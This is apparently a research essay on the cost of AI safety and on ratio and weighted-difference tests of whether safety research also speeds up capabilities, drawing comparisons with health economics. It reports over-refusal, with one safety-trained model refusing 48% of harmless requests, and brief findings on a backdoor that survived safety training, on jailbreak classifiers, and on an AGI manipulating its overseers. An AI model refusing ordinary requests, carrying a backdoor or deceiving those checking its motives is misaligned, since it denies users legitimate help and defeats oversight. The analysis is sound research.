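Some problems can be solved for good. Engineers can keep using fire-resistant materials as buildings get larger, for instance. If $1 billion of research solves such a problem, the safety tax is 10% when developers have spent $10 billion on capabilities, and 0.1% when they have spent $1 trillion. Other problems are more like computer security, where each advance gives attackers new ways to attack and defenders have to keep spending. Most problems are a mixture of the two.

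Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to rise to a peak and then fall. A weak technology needs little protection, and once a technology is mature, people pay only to run known safeguards because nothing important is left to discover. In between, they must also pay for the research that finds those safeguards. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether the world manages to pay. He thinks a tax that never exceeds 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay, whereas spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden or long peak would also make the tax harder to pay. Safety is a matter of degree, so he draws a separate curve for each level of risk. For AI these curves may lie far apart, because we have little idea how hard the problem is.

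*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) tentatively places the peak of the safety tax at the point when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time much stronger systems exist, researchers will probably have worked out most of the theory of how to align them. In the middle period, AI may also automate capabilities research faster than safety research, partly because progress on capabilities is easier to score. That would raise the tax when it is already high, whereas automating safety research first would lower it.

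Jeremy Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has started to measure how these costs grow. He models the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, for a model of size *N*, as

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

If the budget grows in proportion to size, the share spent on safety falls when the exponent α is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. For small text classifiers, the computing power needed to get attacks' success rate below 10% had an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions. For sycophancy it was 0.89, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Training with the known trigger removed it quickly, but it survived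 safety training without the trigger at four of the five sizes.

These exponents suggest a falling tax for some risks, but they may understate the tax for larger models. Canale proves that if risks grow at different rates, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, and measurements on small models underestimate the total. Imagine two risks that each take 1 unit of resources to control at size 1, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. At size 10 they take 19 units together, so the amount per unit of size has fallen slightly, from 2 to 1.9. At size 1,000 they take about 4,000 units, and the amount per unit of size has risen to 4. Canale's own exponents for false answers and risky dispositions also rose towards 1 among the larger models.

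### What recent methods cost

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training could make a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, much worse at reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version the responses were flat refusals after a short, fixed thought, and in the other they contained long reasoning. Training on the flat refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also made the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model its developers had started from. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable.

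Later methods make that conclusion look too strong. Sun and colleagues calculate two directions in which to adjust the model at each step of training, one that improves safety (*g<sub>s</sub>*) and one that improves reasoning (*g<sub>r</sub>*). If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

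For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (0, 1), a safety adjustment of (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). The aim is to turn a method like D into one like A. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a related projection and reports almost no loss on seven general benchmarks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

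In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text that models were trained on before any safety training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for one of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. After both models had the same further training, the one trained on these documents chose the misaligned option much less often in test scenarios. Its average score on general benchmarks was 4 points lower, though Tice and colleagues were unable to repeat the runs to see how much of that was chance.

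| Method | Safety result, before → after | General performance, before → after | For the developer | For the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusals (Huang and colleagues) | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 | Mixed | Improvement |
| Long reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 | Mixed | Improvement |
| Documents about good AI (Tice and colleagues) | Misaligned choices: 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 | Mixed | Improvement |
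| SAVeR², 7 billion parameters (Sun and colleagues) | Safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | Mixed | Improvement |
| SAVeR², 14 billion parameters (Sun and colleagues) | Safety score: 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | Improvement | Mixed |

For the documents, "before" means the model trained without them. The general scores come from different benchmarks and don't measure some drawbacks. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model in the table appears to be a version that refused 48% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 5% before the training. Extra training on such requests cut the refusal rate to 22%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99 to 96.

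Other safeguards leave the model unchanged but use extra computing power. Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous content with separate programs called classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing use by 23.7%. The new version adds about 1%, because it screens every conversation with a very light check of the model's internal activity and runs a more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious ones. A company that already used the first version can now answer about 22% more requests with the same hardware. The funder might call that a capability gain, but compared with having no classifiers, there is still a small safety tax.

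### What the Pareto test can decide

With the Pareto test, the funder can prefer D to C without setting an exchange rate between safety and capability, and two funders who disagree about that rate can still agree that D is better. This makes the test useful for discarding projects that are worse than an available alternative on both safety and capability.

However, a Pareto comparison doesn't measure the size of the changes. For the funder, flat refusals that cut a model's reasoning score in half are as clear an improvement as a method with no side effects. Tiny differences can also change the verdict. For the developer, SAVeR² is a mixed case at 7 billion parameters and an improvement at 14 billion, although its general score changed by less than one point each time. One of the five general benchmarks is a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, and one more wrong answer on it would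 have made the 14-billion model's average fall instead of rise.

Most comparisons become impossible once there are more than a few measures. The 14-billion model improved on average but lost about 3 points on a broad test of knowledge, so a developer who cares about each benchmark separately would call the result mixed after all. If two methods are equally likely to win on each of *k* unrelated measures, the chance that one of them wins on all of them is

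$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If the measures were independent, the chance that one of two projects beats the other on every measure would be 50% for two measures, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real measures overlap, which raises these odds somewhat, but most serious candidates for funding will still be better than each other in some ways and worse in others.

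## How high the ratio must be for a project to help

Most serious projects make AI both safer and more capable, so the Pareto test gives a mixed result when a funder compares them with doing nothing. A threshold ratio gives a definite answer, because a project makes a good outcome more likely if its ratio is above the threshold and less likely if it is below. Two models that look very similar give thresholds of 10 and 0.03.

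### Two amounts of remaining research

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain, 2015) models AI research as a race to finish two bodies of work. *G* is the capability research left before someone can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do every intellectual task a human can. *F* is the safety research left before people know how to make an AGI "friendly", meaning that it has values humans would favour. In this model, the AGI will be friendly only if the world finishes *F* first.

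They called *F*/*G* the friendliness ratio and its inverse the leakage ratio, which is the amount of capability research that comes with each unit of safety research. In their main example, *F* is 2,000 and *G* is 200, so the friendliness ratio is 10 and the leakage ratio is 0.1.

A project that adds *f* units of safety and *g* of capability leaves the world with *F* − *f* and *G* − *g* still to do. It helps if the world now needs less safety research per unit of capability research than before, and multiplying out gives the condition:

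$$\frac{F-f}{G-g} < \frac{F}{G} \iff \frac{f}{g} > \frac{F}{G}$$

So a project must add more than 10 units of safety for each unit of capability to help. A project that adds 20 units of safety and 1 of capability lowers the required ratio from 10 to 1,980/199, or 9.95. One that adds 5 units of safety and 1 of capability raises it to 10.03. Gooen and Shovelain imagined three projects: a simulation of a rat with a ratio of 6, a mathematics paper with 11, and some technical advocacy for friendly AI with 14. The rat simulation makes matters worse even though it adds six times as much safety as capability.

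The model assumes that both totals exist and that the outcome depends only on which one the world finishes first. It also measures both kinds of research in comparable units, which Gooen and Shovelain left undefined. One reader complained that this treats research like points in a video game, when safety and capability each need particular insights and probably share some of them. Another answered that the two totals can overlap, so an insight that both need would count towards both *f* and *g*.

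A participant in a later discussion suggested instead dividing the fraction of the remaining safety research that a project completes by the fraction of the remaining capability research that it completes. The pass mark is then always 1. This test is equivalent, since (*f*/*F*)/(*g*/*G*) is above 1 exactly when *f*/*g* is above *F*/*G*. A project with 50 units of safety and 10 of capability completes 2.5% of the remaining safety research and 5% of the remaining capability research, so it fails.

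Passing the test is much easier than winning the race. Gooen and Shovelain also imagined a venture that tries to finish *F* by itself while the rest of the world works almost entirely on capabilities. Let *e* be the world's capability output per year, *x* the venture's safety output per year, and *l* its leakage ratio. The venture wins only if

$$x > \frac{F}{G}(e + l x), \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > \frac{(F/G)\,e}{1 - (F/G)\,l}$$

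The table applies this formula to a friendliness ratio of 10. Only the first two rows are Gooen and Shovelain's results.

| Venture's safety-to-capability ratio | Safety output it needs, as a multiple of the world's capability output |
|---|---|
| No leakage | 10 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 35 |
| 11 | 110 |
| 10 | No amount is enough |

A venture made up of projects like the mathematics paper would pass the test every time, but it would still have to produce 110 times as much research as the rest of the world. Gooen and Shovelain called their numbers a bit depressing, but like Guest and colleagues, they thought safety groups could limit leakage by sharing risky results only among themselves. Safety research might also be easier per unit, because people have done less of it and its returns have had less time to diminish.

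The required ratio also changes over time. If the world completes 50 units of capability research and 5 of safety research, the ratio rises to 1,995/150, or 13.3, and the mathematics paper no longer meets it. Gooen and Shovelain warned that if safety research goes too slowly, the acceptable leakage may become so small that hardly anyone can safely produce new research.

### Beating the rest of the world

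Ryan Carey later proposed a model with a far lower pass mark. He added up everyone's contributions to safety, *s*, and to capabilities, *c*, and assumed that things go well if *s* is greater than *c*/*k* for some constant *k*. Nobody knows how much safety research a given level of capability will require, so a higher *s*/*c* means a better chance. A project that adds *f* and *g* therefore helps if

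$$\frac{s+f}{c+g} > \frac{s}{c} \iff \frac{f}{g} > \frac{s}{c}$$

The algebra is almost the same as before, but the project's ratio must now exceed the ratio for the work the rest of the world is doing. Gooen and Shovelain instead compared it with the ratio for the work the world still needs to do.

If the world spends 3% of its AI research on safety, its ratio is 3/97, or about 0.031. Carey's example is a project that is half safety and half capabilities. Adding one unit of it to 100 units of the world's research raises the ratio to 3.5/97.5, or about 0.036. A unit of pure safety research would raise it to about 0.041, roughly twice the improvement. Even a project that is 5% safety and 95% capabilities would raise the ratio.

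Carey concluded that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety. He made exceptions for three kinds of work that might have an unusually large effect on capabilities. The first was research on ideas outside current methods, such as self-improving systems. The second was research on when powerful AI will arrive, because someone who works out what drives AI progress may set off a trend. The third was starting a large AI project for a government, even when the person starting it cares about safety.

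The 3% is an assumption, and an estimate based on head counts would be lower. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimates that the world has perhaps 100,000 researchers working on machine learning capabilities and 300 working on alignment. If output followed head count, a project would only need a ratio above 0.003 to help, and nearly any project that contributed something to safety would meet that threshold.

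People also use this arithmetic to defend training programmes whose graduates may work on capabilities. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities researchers then outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, even though half of the graduates went into capabilities.

A threshold this low is easy to abuse. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that a researcher who joins an AI company to work on alignment will, by default, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one barely good enough to describe positively to acquaintances. It predicts better results from people who have many ideas and are willing to drop them than from people attached to one big idea.

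### Why the two tests disagree

Carey's half-and-half project has a ratio of 1. It passes his test, at about 30 times the minimum ratio, and fails Gooen and Shovelain's, at a tenth of the minimum. A participant in another online discussion noticed that the right rule depends on which quantities are uncertain, but didn't work through the alternatives. The derivation below is this report's own.

Let AGI arrive once the world has completed *G* more units of capability research. Until then, let everyone else produce *R* units of safety research for each unit of capability research. Without the project, the world will have *RG* units of new safety research at the deadline. The project supplies *g* units of the capability research itself, so everyone else has only *G* − *g* left to do before the deadline arrives. The total safety research by then is

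$$f + R(G - g)$$

This is more than *RG* exactly when *f*/*g* is greater than *R*, which is Carey's test with the world's future ratio instead of its present one.

Suppose *G* = 200, *R* = 1, and a project has *f* = 50 and *g* = 10. The project raises the amount of safety research produced by the deadline from 200 units to 50 + 190 = 240. But if the world needs 2,000 units, the ratio required of the remaining research rises from 2,000/200 = 10 to 1,950/190 = 10.26, so the remaining task is harder per unit of capability. Both happen because the project's ratio of 5 is above the world's ratio of 1 but below the required ratio of 10.

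Things go well if the total reaches *F*. If we know *R* and are unsure of *F*, we want the total to be as large as possible, and Carey's test applies. If we know *F* and are unsure of *R*, we want the required ratio to be as low as possible, so that a less careful world would still succeed, and Gooen and Shovelain's test applies. The same project can raise the chance of success in one case and lower it in the other:

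| What is known | What is uncertain | Chance of success without the project | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | *F* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,000 | 10% | 12% |
| *F* = 2,000 | *R* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 | 50% | 48.7% |

In practice both are uncertain. A small project can change the outcome only if the world is close to the edge, where it produces almost exactly as much safety research as it needs. On the edge *F* = *RG*, so *R* and *F*/*G* are the same number and the two tests agree. The general threshold is the average of *R* across those worlds, weighted by how likely each is:

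$$\text{threshold ratio} = E[\,R \mid F = RG\,]$$

A project won't change the outcome if the required ratio is far above anything the world will achieve, because we fail regardless, or if it is so far below that we would succeed without the project.

This makes the pass mark of 10 look rather extreme. A world that produces 10 units of safety research per unit of capability research devotes 91% of its AI research to safety. Anyone who doesn't believe a world would do that, but still thinks success is possible, should put most of the weight on worlds that turn out to need much less than 2,000 units. Carey's half-and-half project fails only if the worlds on the edge will devote, on average, more than half of their remaining AI research to safety. That would be a very large increase from 3%, but someone who thinks alignment is very hard might expect it of any world that barely solves it.

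### Worlds that turn to safety

One reply to Carey made this point informally, proposing that researchers weight possible futures by how much their actions matter in them, as well as by how likely they are. If humanity only just solves alignment, that may be because it turned strongly towards safety, in which case researchers should be more careful about adding to capabilities.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world carries on as now, with a ratio of 0.03, and a 10% chance that it turns to safety and achieves a ratio of 5. *G* is 200, and *F* is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500. If the world carries on as now, it produces 6 units of safety research and certainly fails. If it turns to safety, it produces 1,000 units and has a 50% chance of success, so the overall chance is 5%.

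If we now add a half-and-half project with *f* = 10 and *g* = 10, the careless world produces 15.7 units, which is far too few. The careful world produces 10 + 5 × 190 = 960, and its chance falls to 46%. The overall chance is now 4.6%. The project still does harm, even though its ratio of 1 exceeds both today's 0.03 and the average across both futures, which is about 0.5.

It also matters why the world's ratio rises. If the ratio is 0.03 for the world's next 100 units of capability research and 2 for the last 100, the world will produce 203 units of safety research, an average of about 1 per unit of capability. A project with *f* = 15 and *g* = 10 has a ratio of 1.5, which beats that average.

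If the turn comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an election, the project shortens the careful period at the end. The total is 15 + 3 + 2 × 90 = 198, so the project does harm. If the turn comes when AI becomes capable enough to frighten people, the project shortens the careless period at the beginning. The total is then 15 + 2.7 + 200 = 217.7, and the project helps. The project should be compared with the marginal research it displaces, because the world's average ratio can be too high or too low a standard. Carey's use of today's ratio is most defensible if the turn depends on AI's capabilities rather than the date.

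Automation makes the future ratio especially hard to guess, because AI may speed up one kind of research before the other. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario in which AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, and one year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. If safety research didn't speed up at all, *R* would fall to a tenth of its previous value. Carey's pass mark would fall too, because an earlier deadline would then prevent less safety research. A very low pass mark can therefore be a sign that the world is in serious danger, and projects that clear it may not be enough to remove that danger.

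A researcher's own future work belongs in *R* too. Suppose an organisation's future results will raise the world's ratio from 0.03 to 0.1. It now gets a result with a ratio of 0.05, which is better than everyone else's average. It still shouldn't publish the result, because publishing would bring the deadline forward and leave less time for its own better work.

### If safety is mostly a capability problem

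An early commenter, jessicat, thought Gooen and Shovelain's model had the structure of the problem wrong. In her view, safety research tries to *reduce* friendly AI to a capability problem, by finding a design that would be safe given good enough AI to run it. For example, if one of Christiano's proposals for automating careful reasoning worked, developers might be able to implement it with reinforcement learning, and every later advance in reinforcement learning would improve it. She expected finding such a reduction to take less work than building AGI.

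One of the model's two creators replied that *F* would then be the work of finding the reduction. If that took 100 units and *G* were 200, the threshold would be 0.5, and a half-and-half project would pass. The objection therefore changes only the numbers used in the model.

But jessicat then described a second, harder stage. Once researchers have a safe design, building it may require more advanced capabilities than building a dangerous system does. Say that the safe system needs another 250 units of capability research and the dangerous one needs another 200. Every unit counts equally towards both, so all such research has a ratio of 1, which is below the threshold of 250/200, or 1.25, and the dangerous system always becomes possible first. jessicat concluded that the developers would have to work in secret and avoid letting too many people have the capabilities for too long. The person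 who replied was sceptical that anyone could keep "the most important and dangerous secrets of all time" for more than about 20 years.

Many AI developers now believe that safety depends on capability. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* calls this the "capability-enabled safety hypothesis" and quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that the need to do safety research on frontier systems is a major reason the company exists. Critics see the hypothesis as an excuse to build more capable AI for profit and status. In the model, it means that some of *F* becomes available only after part of *G* is complete. That can justify some capability research, but only until the systems needed for the next safety experiments exist.

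A more recent version says that researchers should speed up the capabilities that would let AI systems do alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues against making this a priority. Before people hand such research to AI systems, the systems need to be good at it and people need to be able to trust them. The paper argues that trust will probably be the tighter bottleneck, since skill is more likely than trust to emerge as models become more capable. If so, a project that improves the skill adds little to safety, because the skill would have emerged anyway.

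### Research that has to happen in sequence

Adding up units of research assumes that any unit can replace any other. Nate Soares objected that some safety research takes a long time however many people work on it. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, perhaps because a new generation of researchers has to find better concepts.

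Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years. It finishes 90% of the safety research and uses up 2/26, or about 8%, of the remaining time, so its ratio, measured in shares, is almost 12 against a pass mark of 1. But AGI now arrives in 24 years and the four long problems need 25, so the safety research isn't finished in time.

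Soares imagined a capabilities researcher replying that many more people and much more money will go into alignment when AGI is close. He answered that even a large number of people can't finish in five years work that needs several rounds of rethinking. This seems right for sequential work, but nobody knows how much of alignment is sequential.

The result in his example also depends on its dates. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no damage, and the 900 person-years would be a huge benefit. If it were 10 years away, the four long problems couldn't be solved in time with or without the project. The bad result appears only if the project shortens the time to AGI from more than 25 years to less. The objection therefore shows that one total for safety research can hide the slow problems that run out of time, but not that every two-year acceleration is disastrous. Soares was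 more positive about theoretical work on the nature of agents, partly because he thought it made more progress on the slow problems.

### Partial success

Gooen and Shovelain's assumption that the order of the two totals alone decides the outcome drew the most doubt. One of them called it probably the most controversial assumption in the paper and hoped it was false. If people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops, they can finish the safety research afterwards, and the model isn't very useful. A commenter answered that the AGI needn't become dangerous within moments. It would only have to start getting people to do dangerous work for it during the weeks, months or years its operators need to check its motives.

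*When is AI safety research harmful* explains that if safety is all or nothing, an extra project matters most when the world has done a medium amount of safety research. If very little has been done, the AI will probably be unsafe even with the project, and if a lot has been done, it will probably be safe even without it. If failures are gradual, extra research always helps.

This can change whether a project helps. In the earlier example, the world has a 10% chance of turning to safety. Suppose that each unit of safety research now reduces the eventual harm by the same amount. The expected total by the deadline is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 105 units, without the half-and-half project and about 110 with it. The project now helps, because its 10 units of safety are useful even in the careless world. When outcomes are gradual in this way, the threshold is the ordinary average of *R* across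 all futures, which is about 0.5 here. The threshold rises to 5 if outcomes are all or nothing, because only the futures where the outcome is close then count.

The truth is probably in between, because some harms grow gradually and others, such as extinction, don't. Someone who expects mostly gradual harms has good reason to accept a lower pass mark.

### When the average does harm

Gooen made a more basic objection to Carey's test. If the average participant does a lot of net harm, a project that does a bit less harm than average still isn't good.

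In Carey's model, research at the world's average ratio does no harm. Such a project produces safety and capability research that the world would have produced anyway, so the deadline arrives sooner but with the same amount of safety research done. Gooen's objection therefore holds only if an earlier deadline is bad for some other reason.

With less time, for example, governments are less likely to agree on a way to stop dangerous development, and researchers are less likely to have an unexpected stroke of luck. In the earlier case, *R* is 1 and *F* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,000, so each extra unit of safety research adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose the world completes 10 units of capability research a year, and each year brings a 1% chance of a rescue unrelated to anyone's research. One unit of capability research then uses up a tenth of a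 year, which lowers the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. Offsetting that loss takes two more units of safety research, so the threshold rises from 1 to about 3.

Someone who is very pessimistic about safety research may see these chances as the only hope. On that view, safety gains have almost no value, and the threshold is so high that the sensible policy is to delay capabilities by any available means.

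Gooen also doubted that the race is symmetric. He thought 100 people working on capabilities might finish before 10,000 people found a safe plan. The model can represent this as a very large *F*. If *F* is that large, the world probably won't find a safe plan in time, and a better ratio improves its chances only slightly.

Both models also assume that a project's findings don't change what other people do. But safety progress can lead a company to take more risks, as in the dangerous valley, and *Notes on risk compensation* shows that the added risk can exceed the benefit. In the example where a project raised total safety research from 200 to 240, everyone else was producing one unit of safety per unit of capability. If the project's success reassured them so much that their ratio fell to 0.79, the gain would disappear.

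## Ratio or weighted difference

A funder can use a threshold ratio to decide whether a project helps, but not which of two helpful projects helps more, because a project with almost no effect can still have an excellent ratio. Christiano therefore proposed subtracting the harm from the benefit instead of dividing one by the other.

He did so in his exchange with Hendrycks, which began in January 2023 in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman had said that capabilities and alignment research were "almost the same thing". Christiano agreed that they overlap, but thought safety researchers who avoided the overlap would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

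Hendrycks replied that the underlying goal is to improve the safety-to-capability ratio, but that researchers should pursue it by aiming for minimal effects on general capabilities. He was treating the ratio as what moral philosophers call a criterion of rightness, which is what makes a choice right, and aiming for minimal effects as a decision procedure, which is how people should go about choosing.

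Christiano rejected the criterion. He thought the value of a project was more like its safety progress minus *X* times the amount by which it speeds up the arrival of powerful AI, for some exchange rate *X*. If each unit of capability brings powerful AI forward by the same amount, a project that adds *f* units of safety and *g* of capability has a value of

$$f - Xg$$

*X* is then the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of capability. Someone who thinks faster progress is good on balance can use a negative *X*, but can't express that view with a ratio.

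### One unit against ten

Christiano compared a project that adds 1 unit of safety and no capability with one that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, if we treat 1/0 as infinite. By the weighted difference, the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − *X*, so the second is better whenever *X* is below 9. If *X* is between 9 and 10, the second project still helps, but less than the first, and if *X* is above 10, it does harm.

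This example has a problem. Christiano defined units so that each takes similar labour to uncover, so 10 units of safety should take about ten times as much labour as 1. A team with that much labour could instead do ten projects of the first kind, which would add 10 units of safety and no capability. That is better than the second project for any positive *X*.

More generally, if the second project takes *m* times as much labour as the first, and researchers can repeat the first without running out of ideas, the second is better only if

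$$10 - X > m$$

The second project is therefore the better choice at exchange rates up to 9 if it takes the same labour as the first, up to 5 if it takes five times as much, and at no rate if it takes ten times as much.

But researchers do run out of ideas. If each repeat of the first project adds 20% less safety than the one before, ten of them add only about 4.5 units. The second project is then better for any *X* below about 5.5, even though it takes ten times the labour of one small project. Christiano expected such diminishing returns. In another online discussion, he guessed that completely avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety research by 30%.

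I think the example succeeds as an objection to measuring value by a ratio, since 10 units of safety can clearly be worth a small side effect. Whether anyone should choose the second project depends on what else the same people could do.

### What goes wrong when we divide

The table compares the two scores for six invented projects, with *X* set to 2.

| Safety | Capability | Ratio | Weighted difference |
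|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.1 | 10 | 0.8 |
| +100 | +10 | 10 | 80 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 10 | −0.8 |
| +1 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |
| +1 | −0.1 | −10 | 1.2 |
| −1 | +0.1 | −10 | −1.2 |

Three of these projects have a ratio of 10, but one helps a little, another helps a hundred times as much, and the third does harm. Two others have a ratio of −10. One of them makes AI safer and less capable, which is a Pareto improvement by the funder's standard, while the other makes AI less safe and more capable, which is worse on both counts.

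Ranking projects with negative ratios separately doesn't work either, because a more negative ratio can mean a better project or a worse one. If two projects each add 10 units of safety, but the first removes 1 unit of capability and the second removes 5, their ratios are −10 and −2. Someone who wants less capability prefers the second, so here the more negative ratio belongs to the worse project. But if the first project had added 20 units of safety instead of 10, it would be better than before, and its ratio would be more negative, at −20.

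The ratio's problem at zero also affects projects with small side effects. Suppose a method adds 1 unit of safety and has no real effect on capability, but the measurement is slightly noisy. A measured capability change of +0.01 gives a ratio of 100, and a change of −0.01 gives −100. The weighted difference is 0.98 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. Researchers who care about side effects will try to keep them near zero, so the ratio is least reliable for the projects they most want to rate.

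### Where the two scores agree

For a project that adds capability, we can divide both sides of an inequality by *g* without changing its direction:

$$f - Xg > 0 \iff \frac{f}{g} > X$$

The threshold ratio is therefore the exchange rate, and Carey's model shows where such a rate could come from. In that model, if everyone else produces *R* units of safety research per unit of capability research, a project raises the total safety research done before AGI arrives by *f* − *Rg*, which is Christiano's weighted difference with *X* = *R*. Christiano's proposal and the threshold models therefore lead to the same decision about a project, as long as they use the same rate and the project adds capability. If the project reduces capability, dividing *f* > *Xg* by *g* reverses the inequality, so a project that reduces both safety and capability helps only if its ratio is below *X*.

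The ratio and the weighted difference can still rank acceptable projects differently. With *X* at 5, a project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability is worth 5 and has a ratio of 10, while one that adds 60 and 10 is worth 10 and has a ratio of 6. If both have the same price and a funder can afford only one, choosing by ratio would select the first project, which is worth less.

### The same dispute in health economics

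Health economists have dealt with these faults before. To compare two treatments, they usually divide the difference in cost by the difference in health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at a quality of life rated half as good. Because cost is the numerator, a lower ratio is better, and a more effective treatment that costs more is good value if the ratio is below what the health system is willing to pay per QALY.

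This ratio is undefined when two treatments work equally well, because it divides by the difference in health, which is then zero. *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of muscle-paralysing drugs for patients with acute lung failure, mentions this as a weakness. Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation*, warn clinicians against assuming that a negative ratio is good news. A treatment that saves €10,000 and adds half a QALY has a ratio of −€20,000 per QALY, but so does one that costs €10,000 more and takes away half a QALY.

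Aaron Stinnett and John Mullahy raised the problem of negative ratios in a medical journal. *The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply* accepted their point, and explained that trouble arises even when only part of the plausible range includes one treatment being both cheaper and more effective. The researchers then can't put a sensible confidence interval around the ratio. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed a difference instead. If Δ*E* is the extra health, Δ*C* the extra cost and *λ* the amount a health system will pay for a QALY, the two common versions are

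$$\text{net health benefit} = \Delta E - \frac{\Delta C}{\lambda} \qquad \text{net monetary benefit} = \lambda\,\Delta E - \Delta C$$

Abbott and colleagues give the example of a treatment that adds 0.5 QALYs and costs €10,000, in a system that will pay €30,000 per QALY. The health gain is worth €15,000, so the net monetary benefit is €5,000, or about 0.17 QALYs. The ratio is €20,000 per QALY, which is below €30,000, so the treatment is cost-effective by either score. *Cost-Effectiveness of Financial Incentives to Promote Adherence to Depot Antipsychotic Medication*, an evaluation of paying patients to take their medication, uses this equivalence to move from one score to the other.

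Net health benefit has the same form as Christiano's proposal, with health in place of safety, cost in place of capability and 1/*λ* in place of *X*. The weighted difference therefore solves the confidence-interval problem too. Suppose a project adds 1 unit of safety and is equally likely to add or remove 0.1 units of capability. Its ratio is either 10 or −10, and the average of the two, zero, is meaningless. With *X* at 2, its weighted difference is either 0.8 or 1.2, and the average, 1, is the project's expected value.

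Weighted differences can also be added across projects, an advantage that *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* (2024) lists for health decisions. For example, a laboratory might have one project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, and another that adds 2 and 4. Together they add 12 and 5, a ratio of 2.4, which passes if *X* is 2. The weighted differences are 8 and −6, which total 2, so the laboratory would do four times as much good if it dropped the second project. A funder who saw only the laboratory's overall ratio would not know that the second project was lowering the total.

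Health economists still use the ratio, however. Detsky and Naglie, in *A Clinician's Guide to Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, recommend ranking programmes by it when a fixed budget has to produce as much health as possible. This works because the scarce resource, money, is also one side of the ratio. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed allowance of capability gains. If safety researchers could add only 3 units of capability in total, they should start with the projects that add the most safety per unit of capability. But no such allowance exists. Safety researchers are short of people, time and computing power, so it is better to rank projects by weighted difference per unit of whichever is scarcest.

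Another difference is that health systems have some idea of their exchange rate. Abbott and colleagues give thresholds of $100,000 per QALY for the United States and £20,000–30,000 for Britain. *X* has no accepted value, or even agreed units. There was a milder version of this problem in the study of muscle-paralysing drugs. Its researchers knew of no generally accepted value for a health gain, so they repeated the calculation for values from $0 to $100,000.

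Researchers often plot such results as an acceptability curve, which shows how likely a treatment is to be good value at each possible threshold. An AI funder could do the same. Suppose a project adds 10 units of safety, and its capability gain is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 4. The project certainly helps if *X* is below 2.5. Its chance of helping is two-thirds if *X* is between 2.5 and 10, and one-third if *X* is between 10 and 20. Above 20, it certainly does harm. Two funders who disagree about *X* could then see whether their disagreement matters for this project.

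### Choosing without knowing X

The best argument for the ratio is that a reviewer can calculate it without choosing *X*. A ratio of 10 means that the project helps for any exchange rate below 10, and each reader can supply their own. If we treat *X* as uncertain, the chance that a project with a positive capability gain helps is

$$P(f - Xg > 0) = P\left(X < \frac{f}{g}\right)$$

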